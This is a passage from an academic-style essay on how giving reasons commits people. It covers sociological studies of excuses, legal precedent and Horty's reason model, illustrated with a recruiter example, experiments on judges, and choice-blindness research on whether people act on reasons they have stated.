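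Scott and Lyman also describe something close to the commitments in Brandom's model. A person who gives an account takes on an identity with it, such as the loyal friend or the wronged wife, at least until the conversation ends. Keeping that identity longer may limit the accounts she can give later, and she may have to explain dropping it, since the change makes people doubt what she said before. But strangers in a bar, who have no claim on each other's future company, can tell elaborate and self-contradictory life stories without fear that anyone will ask them to explain. This suggests that a speaker's commitment depends on her relationship with the hearer as well as on her words.

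### Reasons nobody asked for

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in detail, have found that people often explain themselves before anyone asks. John Heritage argued in 1984 that explanations show the speaker to be free of fault. For example, someone who turns down an invitation because she has to work does not imply that she finds the host dull. Kendrick and Drew (2014) discuss Emanuel Schegloff's related observation that people who make requests also tend to add accounts and excuses. Schegloff took this as one sign that speakers would rather make offers than requests.

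The best cross-cultural evidence comes from video recordings of home and village life. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed about 41 hours of recordings of more than 350 people speaking eight languages, including Lao, Polish, Siwu from Ghana and Cha'palaa from Ecuador. They found 1,100 moments, roughly one every two minutes, when someone signalled a need for immediate help, for example by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach it. People helped about seven times as often as they declined, and relatives were no more likely to help than others. People who declined normally gave a reason, while those who helped gave none.

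This pattern lets researchers identify a norm without asking people about it. If people explain themselves only when they decline a request, they evidently think others were entitled to expect their help. The norm was weaker in one of the eight communities. Murrinhpatha speakers in northern Australia seldom refused requests, but they ignored them significantly more often than the average across the languages. People who may ignore a request don't need an acceptable reason for refusing it. Joe Blythe, one of the researchers, has speculated that ignoring people developed as a way to cope with persistent demands for goods and services.

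These were small favours among people who knew each other, and the finding is more about when people give reasons than which reasons they give. Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, studied the reasons themselves by asking 100 Chinese university students to write down how they would refuse in various imagined situations. The students mostly cited causes beyond their control, and they adjusted their reasons to the other person's power and how well they knew each other. Written answers may differ from what the students would say to a professor's face, but they are reasonable evidence of what the students think is acceptable.

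Fang and Zhao also review studies that compare cultures. When refusing someone of high status, Americans often mentioned plans with a partner or children, while Koreans mentioned plans with their parents or a parent's illness. In another comparison, Americans favoured reasons involving work, study and friends, while Arabic speakers favoured reasons involving family. People in different places may agree fairly well on when they owe someone a reason but disagree about which reasons are good.

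The sociologist Charles Tilly related the choice of reason to the relationship in his book *Why?* (2006). He distinguished four kinds:

- Conventions are stock phrases such as "the traffic was terrible".
- Stories say in everyday terms who did what and what came of it.
- Codes cite a rule, as a clerk does when she rejects a form.
- Technical accounts give a specialist's explanation of causes, such as an engineer's report on a collapsed bridge.

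An acquaintance who has waited five minutes will accept a convention, or stock phrase, as a reason. A friend who has waited alone in a hospital for three hours expects a story, and will probably take a stock phrase as a sign that the other person does not care much about her. Tilly thought that people who give a formula when the hearer wants to know what happened are claiming superiority or distance. In his view, a true reason can offend because it is the wrong kind for the relationship.

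### How reasons spread and wear out

People learn which reasons are acceptable partly because others offer them reasons to use. In *Cooperative Accounts*, Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017) collected cases in which someone offers an offender an excuse. They discuss the work of the anthropologist Laura Sterponi, who closely observed parents who routinely gave reasons for their children's misbehaviour. They also cite a study of scenes in literature, which suggested that parents who demand an explanation and propose one at the same time are teaching the child to tell good reasons from bad.

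Adults also do this for each other. Carter was with four game wardens in a Virginia forest when a hunter dragged a freshly killed deer into the road, saw them and sat down beside it. The deer had no tag, which can mean that a hunter is trying to exceed the legal limit. One of the wardens admired the deer, asked for the tag and learned that it was still attached to the hunter's licence. He told the hunter that the first thing he had to *remember* was to tag his deer. This implied that the hunter had forgotten, and the hunter went along with it. He said that he had tracked the deer for a long time and that, because the day was getting warm, he had been thinking about getting the meat out of the heat. He said he had not thought about the tag until he saw the warden. The warden let him keep the deer, wrote him a citation and later told Carter that the hunter seemed a good guy.

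The excuse protected the hunter's reputation, but he still had to pay, and both men treated the tagging rule as binding throughout. The warden also had something to gain, because a hunter who accepts an excuse admits the act. Many of the wardens in Carter's study offered ready-made excuses, such as "I know how tempting it is", to get people to confess. They said they did it mainly to save time and to stay safe among armed men.

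The hunter had heard that tagging comes first and agreed. A record of the conversation cannot show whether he tagged his next deer sooner, or whether he would have done so anyway after paying the fine. To find out, a researcher would have to follow hunters into the next season and compare those who had given a reason with similar hunters who had only received a citation. Studies of accounts generally focus on the conversation, so they are much better evidence about what people accept than about what speakers do later.

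Accepted excuses can become common. In a poll of more than 20,500 drivers reported by the AA (2018), a British motoring organisation, 32% admitted they had blamed nonexistent traffic for being late. One in ten had invented a road closure or diversion, and 9% had claimed that their car would not start. The AA's president, Edmund King, thought people choose traffic because heavy traffic is so common that others will believe them. The poll did not measure how many listeners believed the excuses.

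An excuse stops working when the same person keeps using it. Scott and Lyman explain this by people's rough sense of how often things happen. Everyone has accidents occasionally, so one accident is believable, but a man who keeps having the same accident gets a reputation for clumsiness, and people keep him away from their belongings. If he constantly blames something that nobody can check, such as traffic, they may stop believing him. The experts in the Los Angeles Times' *Simple or Contrived, Excuses Are a Fact of Life* agreed that even well-made excuses become less effective with overuse, and one said that other people will start to "call you on it".

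An excuse can also lose credibility for people who have never used it. A sociology instructor writes in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Why My Paper is Late* (2014) that instructors find it hard to sympathise after hearing so many excuses that turn out to be false. One student produced a doctor's note for an illness from a year earlier. An instructor who remembers that note may doubt the next student who really is ill.

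These observations are plausible, though they come from experience rather than counts. They fit Andrews's view that blaming the traffic commits a person to allow for it, but they do not show that an excuse creates such a commitment. Someone interested only in prediction would also grow suspicious of a man who met a traffic jam every Monday. A better test would be a case in which a latecomer's colleagues can see from the road reports that every jam was real. If they were judging only whether he was telling the truth, they should accept the tenth jam as readily as the first. If they told him to leave home earlier, they would be holding him to what he already knew and had told them.

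### Who may give which reason

Scott and Lyman observe that status affects who can demand an account and who can avoid giving one. Military officers, for example, do not have to explain themselves to their subordinates. In another example, a Mexican labourer comes home after a night with another woman, and his wife asks where he has been. He says it is none of her business, because she is a wife. She asks what kind of father he is. He answers that he is a man and she is a woman, and so never gives her a reason.

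People sometimes explain themselves even to those of lower status. In one of the studies that Fang and Zhao review, Arabic speakers gave reasons for refusing more often than Americans did, particularly when they refused someone of lower status. A superior may owe subordinates an explanation as a courtesy, even if they cannot insist on one.

Hearers may treat speakers unequally, accepting a reason from some people and refusing it from others in the same position. This inequality matters to the claim that an accepted reason becomes available to anyone in that position. Some of the wardens had broken the game laws themselves as boys, so they sympathised with young poachers and excused them on the grounds that kids do stupid things. A warden may be less willing to excuse a young offender in whom he does not see himself. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare how hearers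 treat the same words from different speakers, which a catalogue of accepted reasons does not do.

The norm can also be unjust in itself. McGeer grants this, citing norms of gender and norms that support unjust race relations. The excuse from biological drives is a good example. Scott and Lyman quote a Mexican wife whose husband told her that the red marks on his shirt were paint from work. The paint story made her furious, but she said she understood that a man is never satisfied with one woman. She would apparently have honoured the excuse that he could not help himself. Among Italian Americans, the sociologist Herbert Gans found a widespread belief that a man and a woman left alone together will inevitably have sex. The belief gave men an excuse, but it also restricted an older woman Gans heard of. Because of it, she had never entered the apartment of an unmarried male relative, though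 she had lived next door to him for almost twenty years and saw him every day.

None of this refutes the normative view, which does not require the shared norms to be good. But it does mean that acceptance of a reason is no evidence that the reason is good. McGeer adds that when people call each other to account, they often end up arguing about what the norms should be, so a demand for reasons can also be a chance to change the norms. However, people who are allowed to ignore the demand can avoid that argument.

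People who have to explain their conduct sometimes use the opportunity to defend it. In 1967 a lesbian in San Francisco told Scott and Lyman that everyone has a right to happiness and love, and that she had been married once and it was hell. The gay interviewees who gave reasons like hers did not seem to think they had done anything wrong, and wanted others either to leave them alone or to become more enlightened. Scott and Lyman listed her answer among the justifications for improper conduct, as most sociologists of the time probably would have. In many places today, few people would think to ask her for a reason.

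## Courts: how the reason given in one case limits the next

Judges in common-law countries such as England, India and the United States publish their reasons, and lawyers quote those reasons to judges in later cases. A university department keeps no such record of the excuses it accepts, so if Jones and her colleague later disagree about what she told him, they have only their memories to go by. An earlier decision that a later court has to respect is a precedent, and the reason it rests on is its ratio decidendi, or ratio. Lawyers have long argued about how a ratio limits what the next court may do. Since 2011 philosophers and computer scientists have also developed a precise model of this limit, which is simple enough to apply to a recruiter with three job applicants.

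### Why a reason reaches beyond its case

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that the racially segregated schools of Topeka, Kansas, were unconstitutional because separate schools are inherently unequal. That reason also applied to every other segregated public school in the country.

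A court commits itself in even more cases when it supports its reason with a more general one. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives because such bans restrict privacy. Lawyers could then cite privacy in cases that didn't involve contraception. Eight years later, the Court relied on it in *Roe v. Wade*, which established a right to abortion. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 but left *Griswold* in place.

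Schauer concludes that anyone who gives a reason is committed, at least presumptively, to the other cases it covers. Suppose someone tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend may well ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse because the second charity differs in some relevant way, or because he has no money left, but he would not have needed an answer if he hadn't given his reason. This is close to commitment in Brandom's sense. In court, such a commitment shifts the burden of argument. A lawyer can simply quote an earlier opinion that supports her side, while her opponent has to explain why those words don't apply.

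The umbrella is a weaker example than Oxfam. If the man leaves his umbrella at home on the next wet day, his friends may be surprised but will hardly feel wronged. Schauer in effect explains the difference when he compares giving reasons to promising. It is wrong to lead people to rely on something and then remove the basis for their reliance. People use published opinions to decide whether to sue or appeal, and judges know this, whereas nobody makes plans based on whether the man carries an umbrella. The argument therefore works best where the speaker invites others to rely on her, as Jones does when she tells her colleague about the papers.

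Courts sometimes decline to follow reasons they gave earlier. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce clauses in property deeds that barred buyers by race. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection restrains only the states, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have stopped the police and courts from removing Black protesters whom a restaurant owner had excluded because of their race. The Court was unwilling to go that far, and it avoided mentioning *Shelley* when such cases arrived. Schauer notes that lawyers typically call a decision "unprincipled" when a court will not follow its own earlier reason. This criticism treats the reason as a commitment, not only as a report of how the judges had been thinking.

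According to Schauer, the conventional wisdom is almost certainly that judges often make a choice and then write as though earlier cases had compelled it. The legal realists, a group of American scholars active from the 1920s, argued that a judge typically senses the right outcome and then looks for legal support. Courts nevertheless treat the published reason as the one that counts. Jones's invented rule about the papers would bind her in the same way, if the normative view is right.

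Giving a reason limits what a person can do later, and Schauer uses this to explain why many legal bodies decide without giving any. Juries return verdicts without reasons, and trial judges rule on objections by saying only "sustained" or "overruled". In the term that began in October 2006, the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It usually rejected the others in one sentence, which by convention nobody may cite as a precedent. Much of this silence saves time, and the secrecy of the jury room resembles that of the ballot. But a court that explains its decision also commits itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, so a cautious court may give no reason or only the narrowest one that supports the decision. The labourer who told his wife that his whereabouts were none of her business kept the same freedom by not explaining himself.

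### The reason model

Schauer does not specify exactly which later decisions a reason rules out. The philosopher John Horty specifies them in his reason model, which builds on a proposal by the legal theorist Grant Lamond. Canavotto states the model compactly in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*.

The model describes a dispute by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A case has three parts, written ⟨X, r, s⟩:

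- X is the set of all the factors that were present.
- s is the outcome, meaning the side that won.
- r is the rule, which leads from a premise to the outcome. The premise is the court's stated reason, a set of factors from X that all favour the winner.

Each case establishes a ranking of reasons. Let X be the set of factors present in the case and premise(r) the reason the court gave for its decision. A set W of factors favouring the loser ranks below a set V favouring the winner if W ⊆ X and premise(r) ⊆ V. The first condition means that everything in W was present in the case and was outweighed. The second means that V includes the whole of the stated reason, so V must be at least as strong as that reason.

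A collection of past cases is inconsistent if two cases rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A court may make a new decision only if the collection remains consistent when that decision is added. A later court must therefore respect the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweigh which, but it doesn't have to reach the same outcome.

### A recruiter and three applicants

Suppose a recruiter rejects applicant A, who has no experience and applied late but has a good degree and a strong reference. She gives lack of experience as her reason. In the model, X is {no experience, late, degree, reference}, the premise is {no experience}, and the outcome is rejection. Her decision ranks {no experience} above {degree}, {reference} and {degree, reference}. One factor can outweigh two because the ranking doesn't depend on the number of factors.

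Applicant B also has no experience, but he applied on time, and the only reason in his favour is a strong reference. To hire him, the recruiter would have to cite the reference, which would rank {no experience} below {reference}. She ranked them the other way round when she rejected A, so she cannot hire B.

Applicant C is like B but also has an outstanding portfolio. If the recruiter hires C because of the reference, she contradicts herself as before. If she cites the portfolio, she treats it as outweighing the lack of experience, which doesn't conflict with her decision about A, who had no portfolio. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Her decision commits her to hiring the next applicant too if he applies on time with no experience and an outstanding portfolio, unless something else counts against him.

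Now suppose she had rejected A for having no experience *and* applying late. She would then be committed to ranking those two reasons together above A's qualifications, but not to ranking inexperience alone above them. B applied on time, so she could either reject him or hire him for his reference without contradicting herself.

| Applicant | Against hiring | For hiring | If she rejected A for "no experience" | If she rejected A for "no experience and late" |
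| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | No experience | Strong reference | Must reject | May hire or reject |
| C | No experience | Strong reference, outstanding portfolio | May reject, or hire by citing the portfolio | May hire or reject |

A has the same qualifications and is rejected in both versions. Only the wording of the reason differs, and that wording determines whether B can get the job. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) make the general point in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* that a rule with more conditions constrains later courts less.

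In *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, Prakken (2021) proves that a simple test gives the same results, provided that the past cases are consistent. The recruiter must reject a newcomer if her whole reason for an earlier rejection also applies to him and he has nothing in his favour that the earlier applicant lacked. B meets both conditions unless lateness was part of the reason, in which case B fails the first. C fails the second because of the portfolio.

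People's past decisions often conflict already. Suppose a colleague in the same firm once hired someone with no experience solely because of a reference. No decision about B could then make the collection consistent, so every decision would be impermissible under the definition above. Canavotto studies Horty's suggested repair, which requires only that people add no new conflicts. She proves that this always leaves at least one permissible decision. The recruiter could then hire B or reject him, since the firm has already ranked experience and references both ways.

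Under a stricter view, the rule model, a court lays down a rule and later courts must apply it to every case it covers. Sherwin supports a version of this view in *Judges as Rulemakers*. A recruiter whose rule was "reject anyone without experience" would have to reject C as well, or else change the rule. Sherwin also discusses Schauer's worry that the facts in front of a judge seem more typical than they are, so the judge may state a reason that suits this case but works badly in others. The recruiter who turned A down for lack of experience was probably not thinking about brilliant portfolios. Such a mistake does less damage under the reason model, because the recruiter can later distinguish C. Sherwin thinks the habit of looking up earlier cases also helps, since it makes judges consider more situations than their own.

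### Reading an old reason narrowly

The recruiter has another way to hire B. She can say that her reason for rejecting A was really lack of experience combined with a late application. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation. A later court treats a fact of the old case as essential to the decision, even though the old court did not rely on it. English judges did this to a doctrine that stopped employees from suing their employer for injuries caused by a fellow employee. The House of Lords read the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

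Mullins shows that this is a serious problem for the reason model. If courts may reinterpret as much as they like, they can replace the stated reason in every past case with all the facts that favoured the winner. A precedent then forces a decision only if the new case has all of those facts and no new facts favouring the other side. The rival result model has the same requirement, and it ignores stated reasons altogether. On that model B was never at risk, because A applied late and B did not. The realist Karl Llewellyn had described the extreme form of the practice decades earlier, as "confining the case to its particular facts."

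The recruiter example works only if applying on time is merely what everyone expects. If punctuality counts as a merit, the recruiter can cite it to distinguish B from A, who lacked it, and hire B. Mullins accepts that the absence of a bad fact is sometimes a good fact, but not always. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but not bribing anyone doesn't count in its favour.

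Mullins instead defends the model by treating reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling. When the recruiter distinguishes C, she only adds to the ranking. When she reinterprets A's rejection, she erases her earlier judgment that lack of experience outweighs a reference. Erasing a judgment needs a special justification, and there are good reasons to allow it only to courts that can also overrule. Even those courts can't change the facts of the earlier case. The recruiter may add lateness to her reason for rejecting A because A was late, but she may not add rudeness if A was polite.

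Other past cases can also limit how she reinterprets A's case. Suppose between A and B she turned down a fourth applicant, who had a good degree and applied on time, and again gave lack of experience as the reason. She can't now say she meant "no experience and late" all along, because the fourth applicant wasn't late. Mullins considers a strict rule that anyone who reinterprets one case must reinterpret related cases the same way, so she couldn't hire B. But he is more inclined to think that she may formally reinterpret A's case alone, and that doing so will make her look opportunistic.

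This is a large concession, since it means a court's wording may, at the highest level, put no formal limit on later courts. But the wording still matters. As Mullins points out, if only facts and outcomes counted, a court would have no stated reason to reinterpret and no need to explain itself. Someone who hires B after rejecting A for lack of experience owes an explanation that she would not owe if she had rejected A in silence. That is a normative expectation in the ordinary sense, and it is what Schauer means by a shift in the burden of argument.

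The model also assumes that everyone knows what the stated reason was, but the reason is harder to identify in most judgments than in the recruiter's one-line explanation. Horty and Bench-Capon concede that judges rarely if ever state the rule of a case explicitly. Mullins adds that in English law the ratio is often settled only as later courts apply the case.

### Whether precedents constrain judges

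The model describes what judges may do if they take precedent seriously. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) summarises the old dispute over whether they do. Formalists hold that the law and the facts determine decisions. Political scientists who favour the attitudinal model think that judges follow their political preferences and use legal doctrine to hide this. Many scholars now take an intermediate view, that judges pursue their preferences within limits set by doctrine and by other people's likely reactions.

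Court records cannot easily show whether precedent constrains judges, because a judge who follows a precedent may simply agree with it. Hinkle (2015), in *Legal constraint in the US courts of appeals*, regards this as a serious weakness in the existing evidence. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning different precedents to judges. The participants need to be real judges, since Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, report that lay people mostly behave very differently from judges in legal tasks.

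Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked US federal judges to decide an appeal in an invented war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention what the defendant was like. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and found that the precedent strongly affected its decisions.

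Because the 2016 study used a weak precedent and only 31 judges, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) recruited 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal and set a prison sentence. Each was randomly given a precedent from a court of the same rank that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant or of a suggested sentence length that the judges had seen. Judges from common-law countries used the documents no differently from judges in civil-law countries, where precedent officially has less force.

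Other kinds of law may not constrain judges much more than precedent does. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 US federal judges to decide a fictional car accident case. They varied which state's court heard it, where the accident happened and which side deserved more sympathy. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions.

These results count against the view that a published reason controls later judges by its own force. They bear less directly on self-commitment, because the experimenters supplied the precedents and so tested whether judges follow other people's reasons rather than their own. The laboratory also had no losing party who could appeal and no colleagues who would read the judgment.

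Tried cases also make precedent look weaker than it is because, as Sherwin explains, people tend to go to trial when the outcome is uncertain. If a precedent clearly covers a dispute, the side that would lose has a strong reason to settle before a judge decides it. A court's reason may therefore constrain people most in disputes that never reach a courtroom.

### What courts have that ordinary talk lacks

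Courts' most obvious advantage over colleagues talking in a corridor, who have to rely on memory, is the written record. A lawyer can quote an opinion word for word long after the judge who wrote it has died. But the record also has to be easy to find. Thompson and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) by having law students write Wikipedia articles about decided cases. They found that the articles led judges to cite those cases more often, and that some of the text of the judges' opinions followed the articles. The cases were equally binding before the students wrote about them, so part of a precedent's practical influence depends on whether people remember it or can look it up.

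Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2025) describes the US federal courts as a hierarchy, with district courts at the bottom, courts of appeals in the middle and the Supreme Court at the top. A higher court's decision can bind the courts below it, while a decision from elsewhere may only be persuasive. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* explains that each court of appeals may decide an issue for itself if the Supreme Court has not settled it.

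Judges seem to follow precedent partly because their decisions may be reviewed. Appeals normally go to a small panel of judges, whose decision the full court can rehear. In *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Hinkle analysed published search and seizure cases from 1953 to 2010 and found that panels were less likely to limit a precedent when its leanings were closer to those of the full court. If only the precedent's reasoning bound the panels, the full court's views should not have mattered. Jones's colleague has no comparable body to appeal to, except perhaps the rest of the department.

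Finally, judges have a professional duty to decide cases and, in important ones, to explain their decisions. Engel and colleagues list the hope of promotion, a reputation among other lawyers and the fear of losing judicial powers among the restraints on human judges. Jones can refuse to explain herself, or say that her colleague misunderstood her, and risk only his good opinion. The recruiter is somewhere in between, because her firm may keep notes on why it rejected A, and a tribunal may ask to see them if B complains of discrimination. Some laws also require the firm to explain the result if it leaves the decision to software.

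## Experiments on people who give reasons: do they act on them later?

The experiments on judges tested whether people follow reasons supplied by someone else. Testing whether people follow their own reasons is harder, because the reason a person gives may reflect a preference she already had. A recruiter who says she values experience and then hires experienced people may have valued experience all along. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to separate the stated reason from the earlier preference.

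### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the pairs, the experimenter instead used a hidden duplicate to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

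Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches straight away. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included everyone who later said that something had seemed odd. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but not when the two faces were less alike.

Most participants therefore explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so it could not have been their reason for choosing the original. If they were sincere, this is a clear case of confabulation. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman.

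The Lund group named the effect choice blindness and then tested it in a supermarket. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and had the shoppers explain their choice while sampling what was supposedly the one they had chosen. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

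Recent work suggests that some of these people knew more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised or thinking hard. The pupils widened after switches whether or not the participant reported anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the switch but hesitate to mention it, and that the results depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the task. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, presumably because it is easier to point out a mistake to someone who seems likely to make one.

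A wider pupil does not prove that someone consciously knew about the switch. But if some participants did suspect it, they were playing along with a psychologist and their reasons were not sincere, so choice blindness would be weaker evidence about self-knowledge. This matters less for the normative view, which holds that a person can commit herself by saying something she privately doubts.

### What people choose the next time

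If giving a reason commits people, those who defended a face they had not chosen should tend to choose it later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 40 people, then showed them all the pairs again without switching any. Participants chose their original face again 93% of the time when there had been no switch, but only 44% of the time when there had been a switch they had not noticed. In the other 56% of those cases, they chose the face they had first rejected and then defended.

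Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, cites this result to argue that human explanations differ from those of AI systems. He writes that participants "kept selecting" the face they had given reasons for. This overstates the finding, since they did so after only 56% of the undetected switches. The switch clearly changed many choices, because people otherwise changed their minds only about 7% of the time. But if defending a face were enough to settle the next choice, participants should have chosen the face they had defended closer to 93% of the time.

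Participants also spent longer looking at the face they defended, and people often come to like what they see more of. Johansson and colleagues tested whether this explained the effect with another 40 people. Half of them went through the card trick. The other half held one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. After holding the rejected face, this second group returned to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% after a switch. Extra viewing time therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

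Giving reasons may not explain the change either. The participants had explained the choice, but they also believed they had made it, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They describe other experiments in which the belief was apparently enough. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations, which they were told would appear on a screen too briefly to see. The screen showed only nonsense symbols. People later gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had chosen, and in a follow-up some of these changes had lasted up to three years. Because these people had chosen blindly, they had no reasons to offer, so giving reasons can't have produced the change.

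### Political opinions after a week

To find out what explaining adds, researchers need to compare people who explain a switched answer with people who merely accept it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison in two experiments with 140 and 232 people, most of them young and recruited at Lund University.

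Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the Swedish state should take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, including two that the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their position, while the rest also had to explain it. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the switched ones. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

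The table shows how many of these later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer.

| Original answer | Experiment 1, same day | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, same day | Experiment 2, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Switched, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
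| Not switched | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The trick with the tablet still had some effect on political opinions after a week, though much of it had worn off and fewer than half of the accepted answers were still reversed. A week is a long time for such an effect to last, and earlier evidence was mixed. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment on faces in which the change had disappeared after a week.

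People who accepted a switched answer and only read it out moved about 17 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than people who corrected one. Explaining the answer added about another 10 points. The whole shift shrank over the week, but the extra effect of explaining did not appear to fade faster than the rest.

This is the best evidence in these studies that giving reasons matters, but it has a weakness: the researchers chose at random who had to explain, but not who accepted the switch. In both experiments, people who had to explain corrected about ten percentage points more of the switches, though the difference was not statistically significant. Explaining may have helped people with firm opinions notice the error. The explainers who still accepted a switch would then have been people whose opinions were easier to move. People's initial confidence did not predict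 how far they later moved, which makes this less likely. But when the researchers compared all the switched answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

Strandberg and colleagues also expected people who argued for longer to shift further. In the second experiment, participants spent an average of 93 seconds on their explanations, but among those who accepted the switch, the time spent had no detectable effect on the size of the shift. Producing any reason at all may be enough, or time may be a poor measure, since someone can make a good argument quickly and then keep talking without adding to it.

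Self-perception theory can also explain the results without assuming that anyone felt committed. The Lund researchers favour this theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. It holds that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they appear to have done. A woman who sees "her" mark on the *agree* side concludes that she agrees, and thinking of supporting arguments makes her surer. She has made a reasonable inference from false evidence. The standard view of folk psychology can accept all of this as a case of someone misreading her own mind.

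The main alternative to self-perception is cognitive dissonance, in which people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of a conflict. Johansson and colleagues preferred self-perception largely because an earlier eye-tracking study had found that participants' pupils did not widen after undetected switches, and so showed no sign of conflict. Grassi and colleagues' pupil measurements contradict that finding. If participants did sense that something was wrong and still defended the answer, some of the later change in their attitudes may come from wanting to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter. That would be closer to a public commitment, but nobody has shown that it happened.

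### When analysing reasons makes people harder to predict

Other experiments suggest that thinking about reasons can make what people say a worse guide to what they do. The American psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published several of them in 1984. In one, people tried some puzzles, rated how interesting they were, and then had free time to play with them. People who had only rated the puzzles mostly played with those they had rated highly. For people who had first analysed why they felt as they did, the ratings predicted their play much less well. In another, dating couples rated their relationships. Their ratings helped to predict whether they would still be together months later, but much less well if they had first listed reasons for how the relationship was going.

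Wilson thought people often don't know why they like something. When they have to analyse it, they come up with reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, and they adjust their stated attitude to fit. The adjustment tends not to last, and their original feeling continues to guide what they do. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting than students who chose without doing so. A few weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice.

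These findings fit the Lund results better than they seem to. In both, finding reasons changes the attitude people state, and the old attitude partly returns. But the Lund group compared one statement with a later statement, while Wilson compared statements with behaviour. A political opinion that is still reversed after a week might therefore have little effect on how the person votes.

Wilson's results count against the idea that people automatically act on whatever reasons they come up with. They are weaker evidence against the claim about public commitment, because the participants were analysing their feelings, not answering a colleague who might hold them to what they said. The experiments therefore mostly tested whether reasons help people control themselves without outside pressure.

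In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how expecting to justify oneself affects thinking, and found that it does not always improve it. People are most likely to be careful and self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reach a decision than about its outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend themselves.

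If the recruiter knows that her manager likes graduates of his old university and expects him to ask about her choice, she may well favour those graduates and then find a respectable reason for it. If she has already turned down applicant A and expects the same question, she will look for more faults in A. She is likely to weigh the evidence more carefully only if she knows in advance that she must explain her method to someone whose preferences she can't guess.

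The review supports part of what Mills said about motives, since expecting to explain an act does affect people's judgement. But this expectation often leads them to choose what they can defend to a particular audience. This is still a form of mindshaping, but it doesn't make a recruiter's stated reason a good guide to what the recruiter will do when a different manager is asking.

### Making a false report come true

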